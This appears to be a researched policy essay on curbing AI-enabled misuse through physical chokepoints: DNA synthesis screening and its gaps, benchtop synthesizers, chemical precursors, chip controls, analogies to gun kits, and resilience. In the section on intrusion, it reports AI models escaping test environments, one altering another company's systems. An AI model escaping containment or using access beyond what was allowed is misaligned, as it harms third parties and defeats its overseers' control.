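Someone with good instructions still needs physical genetic material. Laboratories usually order it from companies that make DNA to a customer's design. These companies measure the length of an order in nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code.

*Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with providers and others in the field, describes how most companies screen DNA orders. They verify the customer's identity and whether the customer belongs to an organization with a legitimate use for DNA. Software also compares the requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms. If the closest match is a "sequence of concern", a person reviews the order. The company then asks the customer for an export license, or for evidence of a legitimate project and proper safety procedures, and decides whether to ship.

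The sequence check and the customer check depend on each other. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so the sequence alone is not enough to judge an order. An unknown customer who orders a harmless gene is little cause for concern.

Checking customers costs more than checking sequences, which free software can do. IFP cites a study that put the cost of human review at $14.04 per customer and that of AI-assisted review, which was at least as accurate, at $1.18. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so human review of a new customer would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a first order, and AI-assisted review less than 2%. Companies that skip the check can still undercut those that don't, which is one reason responsible firms have asked for a legal requirement.

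### Why DNA rather than some other input

Sentinel Bio and its partners assessed more than 200 other points where a government might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and thought none as promising as synthetic DNA. They argue that almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus needs synthetic DNA, whereas someone who cannot get a particular laboratory animal can switch to a different virus. An order for DNA also reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for petri dishes. And few companies make gene-length DNA. IFP counts roughly 200 worldwide, 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU.

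Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, is more cautious. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes her as warning that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. The Sentinel Bio team partly agrees, calling live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint because a person who already has one does not have to build it. Screening DNA orders is therefore most effective against people without access to a laboratory's pathogen collection, who are probably also the people a freely available AI model helps most.

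### How many companies screen, and how well

Estimates of screening coverage differ widely depending on whether they count companies or sales. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that an outsider can identify. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimated in an undated publication that companies in the industry's voluntary screening consortium hold about 80% of the market, which would leave roughly one order in five unscreened.

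Both can be right, because the large companies screen and many small ones don't. Some of the 700 may also screen without saying so. The share of sales is the natural measure for ordinary commerce, but the number of companies that don't screen matters more for someone who wants to avoid screening. That number may be in the hundreds.

Even companies that screen may do it badly. In a test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 providers shipped material to a fictitious customer. Combined, the material would have been enough to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The test included 13 consortium members, of which 12 failed (92%), as did 24 of the 25 other providers (96%), so membership made almost no difference, although the numbers are small. People in the field argued fiercely about the test's methods. IFP reports that several unpublished studies, including one that the essay's writers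 worked on, reached the same general conclusion.

The screening software has done better than the companies. AI tools can now redesign a dangerous protein so that its genetic sequence is harder for screening programs to recognize, and developers have updated the programs in response. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz 2026) tested four updated programs on redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Better software helps only at companies that use it and act on what it flags, so the more urgent problem seems to be how many companies screen orders and how well they check customers.

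Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande built a mathematical model to estimate how many DNA companies would need to screen. It follows a person trying to buy dangerous DNA. At each step the person may give up, find a company that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or get caught, and after a failure may try again. In the model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieved almost nothing, because the buyer could easily go elsewhere. The benefit grew quickly above 50% to 60%, and the team chose 80% as its target.

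These figures depend on assumed probabilities, because no known attacker has used synthetic DNA to build a weapon and so there is no data to calibrate them. They also assume that buyers can't tell which companies screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. The essay therefore advises against publishing a list of companies that screen.

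Under the new American policy, by contrast, the Department of Health and Human Services will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. Scientists need such a list to know where they may buy. But where only some companies must screen, anyone else can also use the list to work out which companies have not been approved. A law covering every supplier would remove most of this problem.

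### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the sequence unless the machine checks it. Few laboratories have one today, but the machines can make increasingly long sequences. IFP says nobody in the world works full-time on securing them.

A manufacturer can build the check into the machine, so that it will not start until a screening service approves the job. Cryptographic methods can allow this even on a machine that never connects to the internet. IFP has also published a proposal for screening purchases of the chemicals these machines consume, which would give regulators a second thing to control after a machine is sold.

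Adding checks to new machines is far easier than retrofitting old ones. The new American policy requires checks on machines that federally funded laboratories buy from now on, but not on those already in use. 王 reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not oblige them to.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The White House issued the policy, known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied mostly on suppliers vouching for themselves. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified service, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards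 and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening services.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violators of the policy can lose their federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The requirements phase in over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. NIST's part depends on funding that Congress has not guaranteed.

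The policy does not bind anyone who works without federal money, as the title of NTI's article suggests. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of human pathogen research in the United States is done without such money. A private individual following an AI model's instructions would also fall outside the policy. Trump's May 2025 order, which led to the policy, had aimed to reach research without federal funding, but the White House can attach conditions to grants much more easily than it can regulate private sales.

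Congress could close the gap with a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Neither it nor a similar House bill had passed by mid-November 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to pass a combined version.

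Britain's guidance, from October 2024, is voluntary. It recommends that companies verify every customer's identity and ask customers to update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The government has since called mandatory screening a priority. A British think tank estimated that a mandate would prevent £3.50 of pandemic harm for every £1 it cost, though any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack.

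The EU's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 is the most ambitious proposal. It would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, and benchtop machines to include screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue and that adoption is expected in 2027. Some member states already have partial rules. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that France, for example, lists synthetic sequences alongside natural pathogens in its public health law but has not told companies how to screen for them.

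| | Binding now | Voluntary or still phasing in | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls | Purchasing rules for federally funded research, in full from October 2027 | Screening by all suppliers (two bills in Congress) |
| United Kingdom | Export controls | Screening guidance of 2024 | Mandatory screening, named as a government priority |
| European Union | Export controls and some national rules | International standards that companies may adopt | Screening by all suppliers (Biotech Act) |

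For now, export law is the main binding constraint in all three places. More than 50 countries have export rules that companies can't follow without some screening. But *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that a company faces a penalty only for sending dangerous material abroad without a license. These rules usually don't cover sales to customers in the same country.

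Purchasing conditions can still affect companies that American law doesn't govern. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of global purchases at 30% to 40%, so foreign companies have a strong incentive to comply. But a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to comply. Laws in the United States and the EU would directly cover about 36% of the companies that make gene-length DNA. A Chinese law would bring the total to 69%, close to the level at which the benefit is large in the Sentinel Bio model. China has no national screening rule, although some of its largest suppliers have joined the voluntary consortium.

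### Chemical ingredients

Governments controlled precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons and explosives, long before they worried about synthetic DNA. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors into three schedules, from the strictest, for substances with almost no peaceful use, to the loosest, for those that industry makes in bulk. Member states must declare activities above set quantities and admit international inspectors. The Australia Group, an informal association of governments, also maintains common lists of chemicals that need an export license.

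Those rules mostly concern states and large companies, while rules on retail sales do more to restrict individuals. Since 2021, an EU regulation has barred sellers from supplying the general public with certain explosives precursors above set concentrations, unless the buyer has a license from a country that issues them. Sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

A seller of chemicals can learn less from an order than a seller of DNA can. A DNA order contains the design of the product, but a precursor is only an ingredient, and many precursors have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning or manufacturing. The seller has to judge by who is buying, how much they want and whether the purchase makes sense for them. This works better against a private person with no plausible reason to buy than against an organization that looks like a business. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that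 killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought its chemicals through its own companies.

AI could weaken controls that depend on lists, because a capable model might help someone find an ingredient that isn't listed. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly covers this by banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. The ban gives prosecutors a crime to charge, but it doesn't help a shop assistant decide which sales to refuse.

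### Intrusion, fraud and abusive images

A person does not have to buy any special material to use a model for breaking into computer systems, defrauding people, or making sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. The model, a computer and usually an internet connection are enough. Banks can block some of the payments that fraudsters need to collect, and websites can remove abusive images. But these defenses act on the results of the crime, whether or not the criminal used AI.

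The evidence on what open models add to hacking is thinner than the evidence on biology. Apart from OpenAI's August 2025 test, it comes mainly from accidents during safety tests. MacCarthy describes how Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, got onto the internet because a testing company had set up the test wrongly, and then altered another company's internal systems. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's site.

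These incidents show what the models can do when nobody intends harm, but not how much more damage a criminal could do with an open model than with existing tools. This marginal risk should become clearer if Meta publishes the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, as planned. Defenders could use the same weights to look for flaws in their own systems, which makes the net effect harder to predict than for a virus.

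### What chip controls can reach

Computing hardware is the only physical input that all of these harms share. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though the terms have changed several times. Chip controls can slow the training of new models, which takes huge numbers of specialized chips. But the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing capable open models, and MacCarthy notes that American startups now use those models widely.

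Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it, but the amount depends on the model's size. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others. If the smallest has 2 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, it needs about 1 gigabyte of memory, which an ordinary laptop has available. A model 400 times as large needs about 400 gigabytes, far more than a normal home computer has, so most people who wanted to use it would rent computers in a data center.

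A government can therefore still act against misuse of the largest open models, for example by requiring data center operators to know their customers and respond to reports of abuse, much as DNA suppliers do. But unlike a DNA supplier, which has to read an order to fill it, a data center operator would usually see only that a customer was renting computing power. To find out what the model was doing, the operator would have to inspect private data that businesses have good reasons to protect.

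Chip controls can do little about smaller models. Millions of people already own a computer or graphics card that can run one, and export rules don't recover chips already sold. Developers also keep finding ways to run more capable models on less hardware. NTIA describes two of them, storing each weight with less precision and deleting weights that matter little. A capability that needs a data center this year may run on a desktop computer a few years later.

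The hardware control is most effective against misuse that needs a very large model or many copies running at once, such as a campaign to break into thousands of companies. It is least effective against scam messages and abusive images, because small models can already produce them on an ordinary computer.

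## How far the gun case carries over to open AI models

Nobody can recall published model weights or published gun files, so the gun case is mostly useful for its experience with kits and parts. How far that experience applies depends on whether misuse of an open model requires anything that a government could regulate as it regulated kits. Synthetic DNA is the best candidate for biological misuse, and computing hardware is the only candidate for breaking into computer systems.

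### Six features compared

| Feature | Gun kits | Synthetic DNA | Computers that run models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does misuse need the item? | No, other guns will do | Almost always, for an engineered virus | Yes, but often only an ordinary computer |
| How many suppliers are there? | Dozens | About 200 for gene-length DNA | A few big cloud companies, and every computer shop |
| Can sellers tell legitimate buyers apart? | Partly, from official records | Fairly well, from the order and the buyer's employer | Hardly at all |
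| Can people make it at home? | Yes, with a printer or mill | Only with a benchtop synthesizer | No need, since most already own one |
| Are violations visible? | Yes, when police recover the guns | Rarely, outside tests | Rarely |
| Is the rule likely to last? | One judge has ruled against it, and ATF is reviewing it | Probably safe in court, but exposed to a change of president | The terms of chip controls keep changing |

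DNA's advantage over kits on the first feature probably matters most. A criminal who can't buy a kit can steal a pistol, but someone who wants to engineer a virus and can't buy DNA has few alternatives without access to a laboratory's pathogen collection.

DNA companies can also apply a stricter default. An American adult passes a gun background check unless they have a disqualifying record, so someone with a clean record who plans a murder can still buy a gun. A DNA company can refuse anyone who doesn't show a legitimate reason for ordering part of a dangerous virus. Such a rule would be very unpopular for gun sales, but for DNA it would inconvenience few people because hardly anyone outside a laboratory needs to place such an order.

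The gun case is most discouraging on home production. Reason's *3D Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026) describes how its writer put together two guns in a couple of hours, apparently with an experienced maker on hand, and concludes that "many, many others" could too. The rule on kits took effect just as printing was becoming a reasonable alternative. DNA screening could lose its value in the same way if benchtop synthesizers become cheap before the law requires every new one to check what it makes.

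It is much harder to see whether controls are working for synthetic DNA than for guns. California police recover thousands of ghost guns a year, so officials can see whether the number is falling. There have been no known attacks with synthetic DNA, and there would probably be none this year even if nobody screened anything. Regulators therefore have to test the system themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Such tests can reveal ways around a control, but not how many real attackers it would face.

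A DNA screening law should be easier to defend in court than the rule on gun kits, because the Second Amendment doesn't protect access to DNA. But the current American policy was set by the White House, and a later president could replace it, as this one replaced the 2024 framework.

Computers score poorly on nearly every feature that would make them easy to regulate. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that export controls are most likely to work on physical technology that governments can identify and isolate, such as quantum computers, which need bulky refrigeration equipment. Governments could also identify and isolate a large data center, but gaming laptops, though just as physical, are far too numerous.

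### A formula for the three cases

A simple formula can show how these features combine. It is an original illustration, not a published model:

**share of misuse prevented = r × c × (1 − s)**

Here r is the share of misuse that needs the item, c is the share of the supply the rule reaches, and s is the share of blocked users who switch to something else. The values below are assumptions. Data support some of the gun values, and the rest are mostly guesses.

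| Case | r | c | s | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kits: crimes with ghost guns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% |
| Kits: crimes with any gun | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5% |
| DNA: laws in the US and EU | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 9% |
| DNA: laws in the US, EU and China | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 44% |
| Break-ins: today's large models | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Break-ins: once smaller models catch up | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5% |

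The two rows for kits describe the same rule, judged against different aims. If the aim is to prevent crimes with ghost guns, r is high, because police found few printed guns while kits were easy to buy. The value of c allows for kits that people already had at home, and s covers people who turn to printing or milling. If the aim is to prevent gun crime in general, r falls to 0.18, the ghost gun share of California's crime guns at the 2021 peak, and s rises because any other gun is now a substitute. The result drops from 43% to 5%. Much of the disagreement about whether the rule "worked" may arise because people have different aims in mind.

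The DNA rows cover people who want to engineer a virus but have no access to a pathogen collection. Each value of c is roughly the share of gene-length DNA companies located in the places named. Doubling c makes the result almost five times as large, because s also falls when a blocked buyer has fewer companies left to try. The formula is weak here because it treats c and s as independent, although they move together.

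The DNA rows also assume that companies covered by a law would screen orders competently. The test with a fictitious customer gives good reason to doubt this. If half of the companies in the larger group shipped the order anyway, c would fall back to 0.35 and the result to about 9%.

For break-ins, r is the share that needs a model too large to run on the attacker's own computer. The rule cannot prevent more than this share of the misuse, however good the enforcement. In the first of those rows, it could prevent only 20% even if every cloud company obeyed it and no attacker switched to a substitute.

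And r is likely to fall as home computers become able to run more capable models. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, compares this to needing less and less uranium each year to build a nuclear bomb. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

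Narayanan and Kapoor would probably distrust all of these figures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that probabilities of AI risk have no sound basis because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to derive them from. That is a fair objection to reading the table as a forecast. The formula is more useful for finding the factor that limits a policy. That factor is international coverage in the DNA case and the need for special hardware in the break-in case.

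### Whether partial control is enough

The best argument for physical controls is that they can be useful without stopping everyone. A background check on a kit does little to stop a skilled machinist, but it hinders casual actors such as a teenager or a man with a felony record. Someone who has an open model's instructions but no laboratory experience is also a casual actor, and has fewer substitutes than a gun buyer because there is no street market in engineered viruses as there is in stolen pistols.

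The best argument on the other side is that a partial reduction may be inadequate when one success could cause mass death. Suppose that five people would each release a dangerous virus if nothing stopped them, and that a screening law has a 44% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The law would have less than a 2% chance of stopping all five. Even a law that stopped 90% of attempts would have only a 59% chance of stopping all five. A gun rule with the same success rate would leave some offenders armed, but each gun it kept from an offender would still be a clear gain.

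This argument supports adding other safeguards to screening rather than abandoning it. If the attempts are equally dangerous, preventing 44% of them prevents 44% of the expected deaths, which matters more when the possible death toll is larger. Another independent barrier that stopped half of the remaining attempts would raise the share prevented to 72%.

But the assumption that all attempts are equally dangerous is probably too generous. People who get past a control tend to be better organized than those it stops, as Aum Shinrikyo was, so preventing 44% of attempts might prevent a smaller share of the deaths.

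How much this matters depends on how far AI lowers the skill needed. The Substack writer oliviahelens writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that for a biological catastrophe, AI need only make it easier for people to design and build a pathogen, without acting on its own. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biology. The trial with novices gives some reason to doubt this, but it used models from mid-2025.

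### Rules that come early and rules that come late

The federal rule on kits came about 13 years after sales of unfinished receivers began to spread, which gave buyers time to stock up. Regulators can still act on DNA before the first known attack.

Toner calls this kind of opportunity an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and when that capability is widely available. During that time, governments can prepare for its spread, for example by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner also favors modest delays to open releases, because they lengthen the buffer.

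The delay before open models catch up with closed ones may be too short for ordinary lawmaking. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. The American screening policy of November 2026 takes 340 days to phase in, even though it didn't need a vote in Congress. If officials start drafting a rule only after a closed model has a dangerous capability, open models could have it before the rule applies. For this reason, Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake.

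Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has already happened, and that rules need more justification when they burden people who are not responsible for the harm. By these standards, DNA screening is easier to justify than a ban on publishing models, because it burdens a small industry, most legitimate customers would barely notice it, and it also works against attackers who don't use AI.

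A control can also speed up the search for ways around it. Stout cites a study of American export restrictions on China from 2007 that found a short-term drop in imports of the targeted goods. The affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the restricted technologies. Stout concludes that such controls at best cause a delay, and that their value depends on how a government uses that time. Pressure on kits may have similarly encouraged gun printing.

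### Gun analogies for and against a ban

MacCarthy wants to ban open models that fail a safety review, and uses guns to answer the objection that only law-abiding people would obey the ban. Gun-control opponents have long made the same objection, saying that "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns". MacCarthy replies that governments around the world have banned guns anyway and made the public much safer. MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous models would drive them underground, where ordinary companies would avoid them.

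The problem with this comparison is that when police seize a gun, they reduce the number of guns, whereas seizing a computer with a copy of the weights doesn't affect the other copies. The history of gun files is a closer precedent than a national gun ban. It supports only part of MacCarthy's case, because legal threats restrained Defense Distributed but did not remove the files it had already published.

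Gun-rights advocates use the same analogy to reach the opposite conclusion. *OSD 384*, a 2026 issue of Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter, says that people usually defend technological freedom with the First Amendment, but that the Second fits better as technology becomes more dangerous. It supports spreading dangerous technology widely, on the view that the good uses will solve the problems the bad uses cause. Its example is the internet, which it calls dangerous, disruptive, lightly regulated and enormously valuable.

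That argument is plausible when the same tool serves attack and defense. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it. The argument is much weaker for a virus, because owning a capable model doesn't make a person less likely to catch the disease, and a vaccine takes time to make however good the model is. The newsletter's constitutional comparison also proves less than intended, because the right to own guns exists alongside licensed dealers and background checks. Treating AI like guns would still allow a good deal of regulation.

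### Where new models come from

Open AI models are easier to control than gun files in one respect, at least for now, because people who download a model still depend on the company that released it for a successor. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that the popular comparison between open models and open-source software is misleading. Programmers can take open-source code in a new direction and build a rival product from it. People who download a model's weights can adjust the model, but they can't rebuild it or make its successor without the training data, which developers usually keep private.

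Gun designers, some of them anonymous, resemble open-source programmers because they can change any part of a file and publish a better version. A new open model at the frontier, by contrast, comes from a company with a big budget and a known address. Governments therefore have a better chance of influencing the next important model before its release than they do with the next important gun design.

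This advantage is shrinking. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues report in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained a total of 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 took to train. Those organizations answer to different governments, so the United States can't simply call all of them to a meeting.

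### Rules on use

Some writers would put most of the legal burden on the people who build products with AI and the people who misuse them. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Developers control testing and release. Websites that host models control what they check and disclose. Companies that build products decide which tools a model can use and which actions need a person's approval. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

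Buytaert compares this to road safety. Carmakers have to meet safety standards, drivers need licenses, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to someone who could have prevented a crash, though no single rule prevents them all.

Buytaert would allow blocking a release only as a last resort, and only if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model made catastrophic harm much easier, but expected that one eventually would. By the time the Liberator case reached the appeals court, blocking the gun's files would have met neither condition, because Americans could buy better guns as kits and the files were already on other sites.

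The preference for rules on conduct has some history. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to criminalize publishing bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also used the Arms Export Control Act, which it later applied to Defense Distributed, to investigate a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid most of the encryption controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

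Regulating conduct is difficult when someone runs an open model at home, because that person can avoid most of Buytaert's layers. They can build the product, set its permissions and remove the requirement for human approval. The only rule left is the one against deliberate misuse, which works through fear of punishment. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people in China used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited. Buytaert accepts that release could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control over a truly dangerous model.

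The principle extends to DNA companies, since they decide whether to ship an order, though Buytaert doesn't discuss them. So physical controls can fill the gap that an open model leaves in this scheme if the harm requires something physical.

Stout would have companies that offer access to models through their own servers police misuse. These companies can see payment details and patterns of use before any regulator can, but the approach works only when a company hosts the model.

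Lawmakers could instead regulate the tool itself, as New York and California are trying to do with 3D printers. According to 3D Printing Industry, the commentator Weinberg accepts gun control as legitimate but objects to making every printer inspect every job. Weinberg thinks rules that depend on central points of control are hard to sustain once people everywhere can share designs and make things for themselves. AI models have a related problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because the harmful plan exists only in the attacker's own software. A filter strict enough to stop fraudulent emails would therefore block marketing emails too.

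### Adapting to what has already spread

Bernardi and colleagues offer the most systematic account of what else a society can do. They divide the path to harm into stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Limits on training or releasing models act on the first two stages. The paper calls everything later "adaptation" and divides it into three groups:

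- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, for example by limiting access to materials or by threatening punishment.
- Defense stops a harmful use from succeeding, as when a company's software blocks a fraudulent email.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example with backup power for a hospital after an attack on the grid.

In these terms, the kit rule and DNA screening are both forms of avoidance, so they are only a small part of possible adaptation. The formula gives physical controls very little effect on break-ins, so adaptation there has to rely mostly on defense and remedy. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* similarly predicts that protection against AI misuse will look more like fraud prevention than nuclear nonproliferation.

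Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar position by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons was enormously expensive but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent material for AI and think keeping capable models from spreading would require ever more intrusive rules. They also call this approach brittle, since a single breakthrough in cheaper training could defeat it. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover. In biology, that includes screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

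Their own example shows that a particular harm can have a bottleneck even if AI itself has none. But physical controls can be brittle too, since cheap, unrestricted benchtop synthesizers could defeat DNA screening. That is a reason to combine screening with vaccines and disease monitoring, which would still help if screening failed.

In cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on precedent. For years, free tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws, and defenders made good use of these tools because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that for a time on the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

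This is in tension with Kapoor and Narayanan's best-known claim, that organizations take a long time to adopt AI. A hospital may need years to replace its old software, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it appears. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change, but this means that the slow adoption they find reassuring about jobs is bad for defense.

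The sharpest criticism comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of forecasters who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. They argue that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, rather than the most careful ones. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. They also deny that governments can set a risk aside because it is speculative. If they are right about the speed, there may not be time to complete even one round of the process that Bernardi and colleagues recommend, which is to identify a risk, choose a response and measure the results.

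People who favor adaptation mostly concede that its weak point is speed. Bernardi and colleagues say AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known. Toner is pessimistic about how the world would fare if several new threats arrived within a few years. On the other side, oliviahelens rejects nearly everything in the case for AI as a normal technology but accepts that its policy conclusions about resilience could still be right.

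Despite this partial agreement, governments have done little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defense. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier argued that resilience is neglected because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which the American government finds difficult, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a handful of AI companies. Mandatory DNA screening is among the simplest measures on their list, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November 2026.
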